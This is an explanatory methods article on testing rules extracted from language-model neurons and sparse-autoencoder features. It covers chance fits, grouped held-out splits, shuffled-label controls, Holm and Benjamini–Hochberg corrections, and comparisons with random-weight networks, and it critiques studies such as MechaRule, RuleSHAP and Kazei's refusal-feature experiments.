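The two-neuron rule from the first section fired on 80 of 1,000 prompts and caught 60 of the model's 100 errors, leaving 920 prompts, 40 of them errors. If each of 156,800 meaningless clauses fires on five of those 920 prompts, most will catch no errors, but about 120 will catch three or more by luck.

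Adding a clause that catches three true firings raises the rule's recall from 0.60 to 0.63 and its MCC from 0.64 to 0.65. But on 1,000 new prompts of the same kind, the clause would add about 0.2 true firings and 4.8 false ones, and the MCC would drop to 0.62.

MechaRule adds clauses only while the MCC rises. This condition is stricter than requiring recall to rise, because the MCC also counts false firings, but the example shows that a clause can still meet it by chance. Scoring the clauses on separate validation examples helps, but selection bias returns if the search compares many clauses on the same validation examples.

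### What each brake costs

The simplest way to get fewer spurious rules is to allow only short ones. With 50 predicates there are 4,900 rules with two conditions, and if each fires on ten coin tosses, about 5 will be perfect by luck instead of 153. But the rule learner can then no longer express a real rule that needs three conditions, and at best returns a two-condition version that is too broad.

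Setting a minimum coverage also works well. If each three-condition rule has to be right on 20 examples instead of 10, the expected number of rules that pass by chance is again about 0.15. But this excludes a real rule that fires on only 15 examples, and rare behaviours are often the ones an auditor most wants to find.

Sovrano and colleagues count a MechaRule rule as high-quality only if it covers at least 0.5% of the data. Because this minimum is a percentage, it protects less against false rules when the data set is small. It amounts to about 1,800 of their arithmetic prompts but only six of the 1,024 problems in HANS, their language-inference test. A meaningless rule that is right half the time would have a 1 in 64 chance of being right on all six.

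Description length adjusts for the number of rules automatically. Specifying one rule out of 156,800 takes $\log_2 156{,}800 \approx 17.3$ bits, and each coin toss that the rule predicts correctly saves about one bit. A rule that is right on all ten of its examples saves only 10 bits, so it isn't worth including. It would need to be right on about 18. A two-condition rule takes only 12.3 bits to specify, so it needs less evidence. This method also misses a real three-condition rule that fires on 15 examples.

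*Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) tests a rule learner with part of this safeguard removed. The learner normally applies a local test based on description length while it searches. In 100 simulated data sets, a single variable, $X_1$, defined the true rule. Without the local test, the learner returned several longer rules that also involved irrelevant variables, and each described only part of the true rule.

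On other data, switching the test off also led to more and longer rules, although predictions didn't always get much worse. These rules are spurious in a slightly different way from the lucky ones above, because the fragments may predict well together but would mislead a reader into thinking the irrelevant variables mattered. The rule learner's objective was still to minimise overall description length, but this didn't keep the search from going wrong at intermediate steps.

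Pruning removes unnecessary conditions that the rule learner has added. *Adjusting for Multiple Testing in Decision Tree Pruning* (Jensen, 1997) warns that the unnecessary parts of an overfitted model reflect only random variation and can mislead users. But pruning can also remove a real exception. Suppose a rule includes a condition for an exception that applies to 2% of the cases in which the rule would otherwise fire. If the pruning data contain 30 of those cases, then more than half of the time none of them involves the exception. The condition then appears to do nothing, and a method that prefers shorter rules will drop it.

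The LASSO penalty in RuleFit depends on how often a rule fires as well as how accurate it is. With squared error as the loss, a rule considered on its own gets a nonzero weight only if

$$2n|d| > \lambda$$

where $n$ is the number of examples on which it fires and $d$ is the difference between the average outcome on those examples and the overall average. A rule that is perfect on ten coin tosses has $2 \times 10 \times 0.5 = 10$, so a $\lambda$ of 10 removes it. The same $\lambda$ removes a real rule that is right on all ten of its firings, because the numbers are identical. A weak rule that fires on 100 examples and raises the share of "yes" from 50% to 60% scores 20 and stays.

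The LASSO penalty does not guarantee a short list of rules or a thorough search. Even with the penalty, RuleSHAP returned about 1,550 rules per model in Sovrano's test, and RuleFit returned even more but missed many of the triggers.

### Searching first and checking later

MechaRule uses RuleSHAP with the LASSO switched off. Sovrano and colleagues use it mainly to propose as many plausible rules as possible, and rely on later steps to reject the bad ones. This order is sensible because later checks can remove a false rule but can't restore a real one that the search has dropped.

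A search that misses fewer real rules also leaves more false ones for the later checks to remove. A language model proposes up to 16 predicates in each of ten rounds, on top of the handwritten ones. Even 160 predicates would allow 5.4 million three-condition rules, though MechaRule discards some predicates first and its trees examine only some of the combinations. The language model proposes predicates by comparing successes with failures, so they have already been selected once. MechaRule then runs a separate rule search for each neuron it finds.

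The number of resulting rules that pass depends heavily on which examples the researchers use to score them. An all-fit score uses examples that helped to choose the rule, while a held-out score uses examples that were not used to choose it. The table gives the number of neurons whose rules reach each MCC threshold, across both main tasks and all the models.

| MCC threshold | All-fit (of 1,343 neurons) | Held-out (of 1,486 neurons) |
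|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,210 (90%) | 399 (27%) |
| 0.90 | 926 (69%) | 12 (0.8%) |

Raising the all-fit threshold is a poor substitute for testing on new data. Even at 0.90, more than twice as many neurons pass as in the held-out test at 0.70. A real rule or a long search can produce a very high all-fit score, and a stricter threshold doesn't separate the two.

In this sweep, all-fit scores near 0.90 are common and held-out scores near 0.90 are extremely rare. The gap between the two columns isn't a count of spurious rules, however. Their totals differ, so they don't cover exactly the same neurons, and a rule that fails with a held-out MCC of 0.65 probably still describes something real.

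Some restrictions on the search lose fewer real rules than others. In arithmetic on Qwen2-1.5B, Sovrano and colleagues raised the minimum strength (the share of prompts that ablating the neuron must flip) from 0.2 to 0.5. The number of neurons with a rule fell from 37 to 15, but the number with an all-fit MCC of at least 0.70 stayed at 10, so the stricter threshold seems to have removed only neurons without good rules. Shortening the list of candidate neurons from about 43,000 to 25,000 reduced the number with good rules from 10 to 6. These are small numbers from one model, and all-fit scores are generous, but they suggest that the choice of restriction matters more than the number of restrictions.

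### What the fake-rule control tests

As a control, Sovrano and colleagues shuffled the labels for which prompts the model got right, then learned the starting rules from the shuffled labels so that the rules would be meaningless. With these rules, the number of neurons that passed the held-out test at 0.70 fell from 399 to 124.

A rule that passes in the control can be just as real as one that passes in the main experiment. The shuffling affects only the search for neurons, and the flips that each neuron's rule has to predict are still real. The control therefore doesn't show that chance alone would produce about 124 of the 399 passes.

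The control measures how much a good division of the prompts helps to find neurons, rather than how often the method finds rules in noise. Only 242 neurons had rules in the control, so the share that passed was 51%, compared with 27% in the main experiment. If the control did measure how often the method finds rules in noise, a 51% pass rate would be a serious problem for the method.

On HANS, dividing the prompts well made much less difference. In Qwen2-7B, the fake rules led to 26 neurons with rules, and the learned rules led to 29. At an MCC threshold of 0.85, 17 of the 26 and 21 of the 29 passed. A neuron that flips most answers has a strong effect in any large group of prompts, so a random division can reveal it too.

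It isn't clear why the passing share is higher with fake rules across the two main tasks. The fake rules may tend to lead to neurons whose flips are easy to predict. Or the totals may combine runs with very different pass rates, with more of the control's neurons coming from runs where passing was easy. To find out how many rules pass by luck, researchers would have to shuffle each neuron's flips and learn its rule again.

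### More held-out passes than all-fit passes

In one run, for arithmetic on Qwen2-7B, 114 neurons passed at 0.70 on held-out examples but only 41 of 135 passed on the all-fit score, the reverse of the usual order. Overfitting can't explain this, because it makes all-fit scores too high.

One possible reason is that the two scores belong to different rules. A rule learned from all the examples may differ from one learned from the training examples alone, especially when the search adds one clause at a time and an early choice affects all the later ones.

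Noise in the held-out scores could also contribute. Sovrano and colleagues count a neuron as passing in one of their charts if its best rule passes. Suppose a neuron has ten candidate rules, each with a true MCC of 0.60, and the held-out set is small enough that a score is typically off by 0.08. If the errors were independent, at least one of the ten would score 0.70 or higher about two thirds of the time. Choosing the best rule by its held-out score would then reintroduce the selection bias that the held-out test is supposed to remove.

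The MCC also depends on how common flips are. A rule that catches 80% of flips and fires on 5% of other examples has an MCC of 0.76 if half of the examples flip, but 0.58 if only 5% do. So a rule could pass on one set and fail on another only because flips are more common in the first. This explanation seems less likely, because Sovrano and colleagues split the data so that both parts include examples from each cluster of similar prompts, which should make the parts fairly similar.

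This run narrows the overall gap. Without it, 1,169 neurons pass on the all-fit score and 285 pass on held-out examples, so the ratio rises from about three to one to about four to one.

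## How should extracted rules be tested on held-out data?

Test examples can influence a rule at several points between the raw prompts and the final score, so the order of the steps in a held-out test matters. The first step comes before the search for predicates, neurons or rules.

### Split by group first

Researchers often build prompts from templates or make many versions of the same text. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates, with 20 prompts each, and the model errs on every prompt from 25 of the templates and on none from the others. A rule learner finds "if the prompt mentions a date, the model errs", which fires only on prompts from three templates, all of which produce errors. If the test set is a random half of the prompts, the rule will be right all of the roughly 30 times it fires there. But these firings amount to only three observations, because they come from three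 templates, and three templates picked at random would all produce errors about one time in eight.

All prompts from the same template should go in the same part of the data, either training or test. The test then shows whether the rule holds for templates that the search never used. Where there are no templates, researchers can group prompts by topic, source document, or clusters of similar texts. The right grouping depends on what the rule is for. If it will monitor requests on new topics, the test part should contain topics that are missing from the training part.

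This kind of split makes scores noisier, because their accuracy depends mainly on the number of groups. Ten templates give only a rough estimate, even if they contain 200 prompts.

A stratified split, by contrast, puts some examples from every cluster in both parts. This helps check whether a rule holds for more examples of the same kinds, but it also tends to put near-copies in both parts.

### Keep every choice inside the training part

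After the split, only the training part should influence the thresholds, the list of predicates, the selection of neurons and the choice of rules.

Selecting neurons on all the data, including the held-out examples, is an easy mistake that can ruin the test. Suppose a researcher tries to predict a coin toss from 10,000 neurons, with one yes-or-no rule per neuron and 100 examples. By luck, the best rule will match the outcome on about 69 of the 100 examples. If the researcher selects it using all 100 and then checks it on 30 "held-out" ones, it will be right on about 69% of those too, because the researcher used them to select it. If the researcher selects the best rule using only the other 70 examples, it will be right on about half of the 30.

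Predicates can also leak test information, though less obviously. A person or language model that reads all the failures before the split might propose "the result is between 175 and 200" because several test examples failed in that range. The predicate then looks like background knowledge, although it came from the test outcomes.

Calculations that ignore the outcome, such as a neuron's average activation, usually do much less harm when they include held-out data, but using only the training data is still simplest.

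### Freeze the rules, then score them once

Researchers often need a second part of the data to choose between penalties, rule learners or candidate rules for the same neuron. Selection bias makes the winner's score on that part too high, so a fair score requires a third part. A common split is 60% for training, 20% for choosing and 20% for the final test.

Before looking at the third part of the data, the researcher should write down the exact rules with their thresholds, the score to calculate, and the value that counts as a pass. If a rule fails and the researcher adjusts it and retests it on the third part, that part has become training data.

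When there are too few examples to split into three parts, researchers can run the whole procedure five times, holding out a different fifth of the groups each time. This tests the procedure rather than one particular rule, since each run may return different rules.

### Controls

Shuffling the outcomes helps estimate how many rules pass by chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the outcomes to the examples and reruns every step that uses them, from proposing predicates to computing the final score. If shuffled runs return an average of 3 passing rules and the real run returns 40, we should expect about 3 of the 40 to have passed by chance. If many rules pass on shuffled data, test outcomes have often leaked into the search.

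When prompts are generated from templates, a permutation test should shuffle each template's outcomes as a block. Shuffling outcomes prompt by prompt would separate the outcomes of near-identical prompts, and the test would then underestimate how often a rule does well by chance.

Matched negatives make the test harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that an AND of features can separate all the observed examples and still fire in large regions where there are no examples. Researchers can fill some of those regions with examples that meet all but one of the rule's conditions. For "the first number is divisible by 3 and the result is between 175 and 200", they would include examples whose result is in this range but whose first number isn't divisible by 3, and examples whose first number is divisible by 3 but whose result is outside the range. Matching the examples in length and frequency,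 as in the tests of word rules for SAE features, serves a similar purpose. Scores on matched negatives belong in a separate column, because false alarms will usually be more common there than in ordinary use.

Each rule should also be compared with shorter versions of itself. Hämäläinen and Webb give the example of men, prostate cancer and names that contain a "G". The rule "if a patient has prostate cancer and a name with a G, the patient is male" would pass any held-out test, but the letter adds nothing to the prediction. Suppose a two-condition rule is right on 90 of 100 held-out firings, and a version with a third condition is right on 46 of 50. The two-condition rule must be right on 44 of the 50 firings that the third condition excludes. The difference between 46 and 44 could easily be due to chance, so there is no good reason to keep the third condition.

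Researchers need planted rules, like the hidden triggers in the RuleSHAP benchmark, to test which rules the search misses, because none of these controls shows that. For rules about neurons, they can do this without changing the model. They pick a rule, replace the recorded flips with artificial ones that follow it 90% of the time, and check whether the rule learner recovers it. Repeating this with weaker and rarer rules shows where the method starts to fail.

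Such a test needs a definition, chosen in advance, of what counts as a false rule. Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011), in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, planted one rule in each of many artificial tables and found that many related rules also looked significant because they fired on many of the same rows. They counted a related rule as false only if it still looked significant after they had subtracted the planted rule's effect. If they had counted all the related rules as false, nearly everything any of their methods found would have been a false discovery.

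### Rare targets

The two-neuron rule in the first section lost most of its precision when errors were rarer than in the test. In general, if the target occurs in a share $b$ of cases, and the rule has recall $r$ and fires on a share $f$ of the other cases, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a rule has a recall of 0.9 and a 5% false-alarm rate. On a balanced test set, its precision is $0.45/(0.45 + 0.025) \approx 0.95$. If the target occurs in only 1% of 10,000 cases, the rule catches 90 of the 100 targets but also flags 495 of the 9,900 other cases, so its precision falls to $90/585 \approx 0.15$.

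For half of this rule's alarms to be right at that frequency, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 330 negative examples with no false alarms. Friedman and colleagues used 50 negatives for each attention feature, which is far too few, because a rule that fires on none of them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 5.8% at the same confidence level.

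A rule's precision should also be compared with the base rate of the outcome it predicts. If the outcome occurs in 90% of all cases, a rule with a precision of 0.85 picks out cases in which the outcome is less common than usual. Hämäläinen and Webb describe an extreme example from the Covtype benchmark data set. When rules were selected in the traditional way, by minimum coverage and precision, the top 197 million all had precision below the base rate.

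### Small samples

A rule that is right on 18 of 20 held-out firings has a measured precision of 0.90, but its 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. A rule whose true precision was at the lower limit would have a 2.5% chance of being right on 18 or more of the 20, and one at the upper limit would have a 2.5% chance of being right on 18 or fewer. MechaRule uses this method when deciding which groups of neurons to drop.

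With 180 right out of 200, the interval would be about 0.85 to 0.94. Both calculations assume that the firings are independent. If the 20 firings come from four templates, the true uncertainty could be much larger.

### Correcting for many rules

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the rule has no connection with the outcome. If a rule is right 18 times out of 20, the p-value is about 0.0002 when the outcome occurs half the time, but 0.21 when it occurs 80% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

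Testing each rule at a 5% significance level is too lenient when there are many rules. Hämäläinen and Webb note that if 100,000 spurious patterns each have a 5% chance of passing, about 5,000 will pass. Two common remedies are to control the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate. At a 5% level, the first limits the chance of accepting any false rule to at most 5%, while the second ensures that, on average, at most 5% of the accepted rules are false. Hämäläinen and Webb recommend the first when a false discovery would be intolerable, as with a new medical treatment. The second is more common in exploratory work.

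The simplest way to control the family-wise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of rules. With five rules, each p-value has to be at most 0.01. Two other methods sort the p-values and give each one its own limit:

| Rule | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.015 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
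| D | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni accepts only rule A. Holm's method, which also controls the family-wise error rate, works down the list, dividing 0.05 by the number of rules not yet accepted, and stops at the first failure. It accepts A, B and C. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It finds the last rule on the list that meets its limit and accepts that rule and all those above it, so it accepts A to D.

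Extracted rules often overlap, so their tests may not be independent. Holm's guarantee holds however the tests are related. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires independence or certain kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg drops this requirement, but it can be even more cautious than Holm.

Permutation methods account for any overlap among the rules. The researcher shuffles the outcomes, say 1,000 times, and records the lowest p-value among the rules in each shuffle. The 50th lowest of these 1,000 values is the cutoff for p-values on the real outcomes, because only 5% of the shuffles produced a p-value that low.

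If rules are tested on the same data used for the search, the correction has to cover every rule the search considered. For the 156,800 three-condition rules in the last section, the Bonferroni limit would be about 0.0000003. On held-out data, the correction only has to cover the frozen rules, so with 40 of them the limit is 0.00125. Hämäläinen and Webb also explain that the Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg methods need all the p-values before they can start, which makes them easier to use after a search has produced a list of rules.

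Holding out data can make real rules harder to find. Liu and colleagues compared the held-out method with others, including Bonferroni correction and a permutation method, on artificial tables of 2,000 rows and 40 variables. Each table had one planted rule that fired on 400 rows, and half of all rows had the outcome it predicted. No corrected method found the rule when it was right on 55% of its firings, and all of them found it when it was right on 70%. At 60%, the permutation method found it in almost all of the 100 tables, Bonferroni found it in 44, and the held-out method, which searched one half of the rows and tested on the other, found it in fewer than 44.

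This is because the rule fires on only 200 rows in each half. Getting 240 of 400 rows right gives a p-value of about 0.00001, while getting 120 of 200 right gives about 0.002.

For rules about neural networks, holding out data is usually worth having less to search. Correcting for multiple comparisons on the search data requires a count of everything the search tried, including thresholds, predicates and neurons that someone rejected along the way, and nobody keeps a complete count. A permutation test doesn't require the count, but it has to repeat all of those choices for every shuffle. A held-out test avoids both requirements, and the loss of search data matters less when there are plenty of examples, as with MechaRule's 359,000 arithmetic prompts.

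### Do the same rules come back?

A rule can pass a held-out test even though a slightly different training sample would have produced another rule. To check for this, researchers can draw random samples of the training groups, rerun the search on each, and count how often each rule is found.

The count depends on which rules are treated as the same. "Neuron 7 is above 0.50" and "neuron 7 is above 0.53" may fire on exactly the same examples, so comparing where rules fire is often fairer than comparing their wording. The search may also switch between two correlated neurons from sample to sample. Anyone who wants to identify the neuron involved should then report both.

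The values in the table can also be unstable. Sovrano tested how much the topic scores that RuleSHAP uses depend on the wording of the request. On 80 topics, 87.5% of the scores were identical across different wordings, and 99.8% were within one point. This is good agreement, but a rule with two conditions needs two scores, and if changes are independent, at least one score would change for nearly a quarter of topics. Some of these changes would cross a threshold and switch the rule on or off.

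A rule's stability across samples is weaker evidence than its held-out score, because a quirk throughout the data set, such as one badly worded template with hundreds of copies, can produce the same wrong rule in every sample.

### RuleSHAP's five splits

Sovrano tested the rules that RuleSHAP found in the ordinary behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. Rules were extracted from five random training sets and checked each time on the topics left out. The score, direction consistency, is the share of cases in which a rule's effect has the same sign on the held-out topics as in training. For example, a rule that predicts longer explanations should also be associated with longer explanations on the held-out topics. The scores were 1.00 for length and 0.96 each for reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity, with a mean of 0.97. Sovrano concludes that the rules describe stable regularities.

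It isn't completely clear what the score counts. Sovrano defines it as a share of held-out topics, but a rule's effect is normally a difference between two groups of topics, which can't be calculated from a single topic. The case study focuses on the top five rules for each output, and five rules in each of five splits would make 25 comparisons per output. A score of 0.96 would then mean 24 of the 25 comparisons, which fits the reported figures exactly.

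Sovrano gives no chance level. A rule with no effect would have the same sign about half the time, so 0.97 is good evidence that most of these effects aren't pure noise. It is much weaker evidence that the rules are right, because very small effects can also pass this test. Suppose a rule raises the reading-difficulty score by 0.2 points, when topics typically differ by 3 points. With 2,000 held-out topics, half of which match the rule, the sign would be right about 93% of the time, but the rule would barely help predict how hard any one explanation is to read.

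Incorrect rules can also pass this test. Most of RuleSHAP's near misses on the planted triggers would probably have done well, because they had the right direction. A better comparison would be with random rules built from the same variables, many of which might also keep their signs with thousands of topics. Reporting the size of each effect on the held-out topics, with a confidence interval, would be even more informative.

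The random splits are another limitation. Sovrano removed topics that scored above 90% similarity to another topic on an automatic measure, but closely related topics could still be on both sides of a split. The topics come from three areas, so a natural grouped test would be to learn rules on climate and health and score them on gender equality.

Sovrano does correct for multiple tests when comparing how highly RuleSHAP and RuleFit rank the planted triggers. The three comparisons had p-values of 0.0008, 0.0009 and 0.003, which Holm's correction raises only to 0.0024, 0.0024 and 0.003. They show that RuleSHAP ranks triggers better than RuleFit, but they don't test whether any particular rule is real. Sovrano also reports that the variables in the ordinary-behaviour rules correlate with the outputs at p < 0.001. With 10,544 topics, an ordinary correlation of about 0.03 is enough to reach that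 threshold, and these correlations don't test the combination of conditions in a rule.

### MechaRule's held-out test

Sovrano and colleagues follow several of the steps above. They don't use the test examples to choose the starting rules or to find neurons. For the held-out scores, they also learn each neuron's rule on the training part alone.

The split is stratified, however, so it tests the rules on more examples of familiar kinds. The arithmetic prompts include every pair of numbers in the range, so "226 + 68" and "68 + 226" both appear and can fall on different sides of the split. If the model treats the two sums alike, the outcome of one partly reveals the outcome of the other.

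This may be a bigger problem in the safety refusal task, where each harmful request appears in many altered versions. A rule that works for one request could pass because the test part contains other versions of that request. The task accounts for 158 of the 399 neurons whose rules passed on held-out examples. Keeping all versions of a request on the same side of the split would show how many of these rules hold for new requests.

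The predicates may also have leaked information from the test set. Sovrano and colleagues stratified the split by clusters in the space of predicates, so the predicates must have existed before the split. A language model proposed them after comparing examples of success and failure, and they don't say whether any of those examples ended up in the test set.

If Sovrano and colleagues split the data only after the language model had proposed predicates, the effect on the final scores was probably small. The language model was shown which answers were right and which were wrong, whereas a neuron's rule has to predict which answers flip when the neuron is ablated. Sovrano and colleagues analyse right and wrong answers separately, so a predicate that only separates the two has no direct advantage. It could still help indirectly, for example if answers in a difficult range are also easier to flip.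 Splitting the data first and proposing predicates only from the training part would prevent the held-out data from influencing the predicates.

They also report no control with shuffled flips, only the fake-rule control. Luck alone is unlikely to explain many of the passes, because a pass requires an MCC of 0.70, and a rule unrelated to the flips would typically score within about 0.05 of zero on 400 independent held-out examples. High scores by luck would be more likely if flips were very rare. The shuffled control would still be worth running to check for leaks and mistakes in the procedure, and it would take little extra compute because the ablations are already done and only the rule learning has to be repeated.

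## What can be wrong with a rule that passes a held-out test?

A held-out test can catch a rule that fits its training examples by chance, but not a bias that the training and test examples share. Suppose researchers want a rule that detects reasoning in text. They use worked solutions as examples of reasoning and an equal number of web pages as examples without it. The word "wait" appears in 95% of the worked solutions and 5% of the web pages. If feature 12 fires only on the word "wait", the rule "if feature 12 is active, the text contains reasoning" will be right on about 95% of held-out examples. More examples from the same sources would only make the 95% estimate more precise. On texts where the word is equally common in both classes, the rule would do no better than guessing.

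### Features that track a surface cue

In 2021, Bolukbasi and others described this problem in BERT, an early Transformer language model, and called it an "interpretability illusion". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term for any explanation that looks valid but doesn't reflect the network's computation.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for such illusions in SAEs. Earlier studies had identified "reasoning features" by comparing activations on reasoning and non-reasoning text. Ma and colleagues did the same for six models, in 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, then tried to activate the 100 features with the largest difference in each combination using non-reasoning text.

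Ma and colleagues first found the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became more active. This range includes small effects, and they classified each feature by its strongest result from several kinds of insertion, which makes an effect easier to find. Large effects still appeared in 23% to 66% of features in the 14 combinations they report in most detail.

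They then examined 248 features that had not responded to the inserted words. They used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each feature detects, write non-reasoning text that should activate it, and paraphrase reasoning that had activated it. Many features fired on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks", whether or not any reasoning followed. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

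These criteria are strict. The search could stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind, and a feature that is right on 95% of ordinary text could easily have six exceptions. The counterexamples show that no feature corresponds exactly to reasoning, but not how often a rule based on a single feature would be wrong. Ma and colleagues also point out that information about reasoning could be spread over many features, so a rule that combines several might do better.

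They offer a simplified explanation of why SAEs might favour surface cues. Suppose reasoning adds 1 to the activation vector in the direction for "wait". It also adds a vector of length 1 that varies with the wording and the steps and is spread over 100 other directions, with about 0.1 in each. If all these directions are at right angles to each other, the SAE's penalty on active features, $\lambda$ times the sum of their activations, shrinks each activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the feature for "wait" keeps an activation of 0.8, while about 95 of the other 100 drop to zero. The SAE therefore keeps the cue and loses most of the rest, even though it is assumed to have already learned the right directions.

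Comparing a rule with one that uses only the prompt can also expose a surface cue. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked small models 784 factual questions and trained classifiers on the activations just before each answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, a classifier predicted whether the answer would be correct with 82.4% accuracy on held-out questions, compared with 70.0% for always predicting "incorrect". A classifier that used only properties of the question, including how difficult a person expected it to be, reached 80.0%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require the activations, so the 82.4% accuracy is weak evidence that they carry information about the model's own reliability.

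### Rules that predict without causing

A feature can predict a behaviour better than the prompt does without helping to cause it. In Kazei's results on refusals, for example, Qwen3-1.7B refused to answer 147 of the questions and gave wrong answers, which Kazei calls confabulations, to 402. A classifier that used the model's activations distinguished refusals from confabulations with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the best classifier that used only the question.

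Kazei then used an SAE with 32,768 features to find out what distinguishes the refusals. The first ranking of features was by how strongly the SAE activates each one when given the classifier's direction, the second by how closely the feature's direction matches the classifier's, and the third by how much the feature's activation differs between refusals and wrong answers. Several features ranked high, including ones for hedging, official language and apologies, but only feature 2191 was in the top eight of all three. It raises the score of the word "As", and nearly all the refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff".

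The MCCs in this table follow from Kazei's percentages, for the rule "if the feature is active, the model refuses".

| Feature | What it seems to track | Fires on refusals | Fires on wrong answers | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4314 | Hedging | 82% | 12% | 0.67 |
| 17077 | Official language | 97% | 40% | 0.51 |
| 2191 | First word of a refusal | 100% | 49% | 0.47 |

A rule learner that considered only whether each feature fires would choose 4314 and rank 2191 last of the three. A threshold above zero would make 2191 a better predictor, because its average activation is 268 on refusals and 93 on wrong answers. Yet 2191 has the best evidence of a causal effect. Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added 2191's direction to the model's internal state just before the answer. At a high enough strength, this made all 30 answers begin with a typical refusal opening. The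 apology feature, 14034, fires on 97% of refusals, but adding its direction at the same strengths never made the model apologise.

Kazei concludes that, of these features, only 2191 has the causal effect. The evidence for "only" is thin, because Kazei didn't test feature 4314, the best predictor in the table, in the same way. The apology feature also had an effect, since pushing it produced eight refusals, all beginning with "There".

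Feature 2191's effect is also narrower than it first appears. Judged by the first word alone, pushing the feature succeeded 100% of the time, but at most 30% of the answers became full refusals. The rest began with words like "As of 2024" and then answered the question. When Kazei forced the model to begin with "As" without changing its activations, 37% of the answers became refusals. The feature seems to control the first word, which only sometimes leads to a refusal.

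Researchers should therefore score an intervention on the behaviour the rule predicts and compare it with random pushes of the same size. In Kazei's experiment, random pushes turned at most 13% of the wrong answers into refusals.

### Rules that fit a network with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with methods common at the time. Parts of its brain appeared to respond. The researchers' point was that this effect disappears after a correction for multiple comparisons. *Go Figure* (2025) notes that many readers misunderstood this, because the study's only figure shows the results before the correction.

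*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks faces a harder version of this problem. A network with random weights still passes information about its input from layer to layer, so a rule about the network can be true and hold on new examples even though the network has learned nothing. Correcting for multiple comparisons can't remove such a rule, because its fit isn't due to chance.

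Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia family of language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature in words and then used the description to predict where the feature fires. Scoring descriptions this way can be a held-out test, as in the version that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes, where the predictions are for text that the language model did not use to write the description.

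In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The descriptions of the random networks' features were still correct. A feature described as activating on "dog" may well fire on "dog" every time, but this reflects the text and not anything the network learned. In a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance, which supports this explanation.

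Trained and random networks still differed. The gap in scores was larger in the smallest models, and only the trained networks had features that became less tied to single words in later layers. A rule about a single word is therefore weaker evidence of learning than one about a topic or a relation that no single word identifies.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to random values and left the language model unchanged. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing the model's output.

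These results are less damaging to SAEs than they look. The closest matches seem to come from a version in which each feature's direction could move during training, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at least 0.8. That allows a learned component of up to 0.6 of the direction's length, which is large compared with the cosine similarity of about 0.02 that a random direction in a space of this size typically has with any given concept.

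In a more worrying test, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, a few common and most rare. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth, a Top-K SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common, so an SAE may lack the feature that a rule about a rare behaviour needs.

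To find out whether a result depends on training, researchers can repeat the whole procedure on $B$ random networks with the same architecture. If $m$ of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{1 + B}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well, this is $4/101 \approx 0.04$. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to classifiers that use BERT's activations to predict whether a film review is positive. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test couldn't distinguish the trained BERT from 100 random versions at any of them. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already present in the vectors for the individual words.

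An activation-to-output rule needs a slightly different test, since a random network's outputs are meaningless. Researchers could try to predict the trained model's refusals or errors from the random network's activations. If these predictions are as accurate as the rule's, the rule probably depends on information already in the prompt.

### Different rules that fit equally well

A rule can pass all of these tests and still be one of several that fit. For example, the top rules from RuleSHAP and RuleFit fitted the planted triggers about equally well. These rules gave different results for some topics, so more examples could help to separate them, but sometimes no example can separate the rules that fit.

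*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Neurons A and B both copy the same yes-or-no input, and the output is "yes" if either neuron is active. The rules "A is active", "B is active" and "A or B is active" all predict the output correctly on every possible input, so no held-out test can distinguish between them. Preferring the shortest rule doesn't help either, because "A is active" and "B is active" are equally short.

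An intervention can tell these rules apart. If we set the input to "no" and force A to be active, the output becomes "yes", which the rule about B fails to predict. Forcing B to be active rules out the rule about A in the same way. Only the rule "A or B" predicts both results. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which neurons to force, and backup routes may matter only for some inputs.

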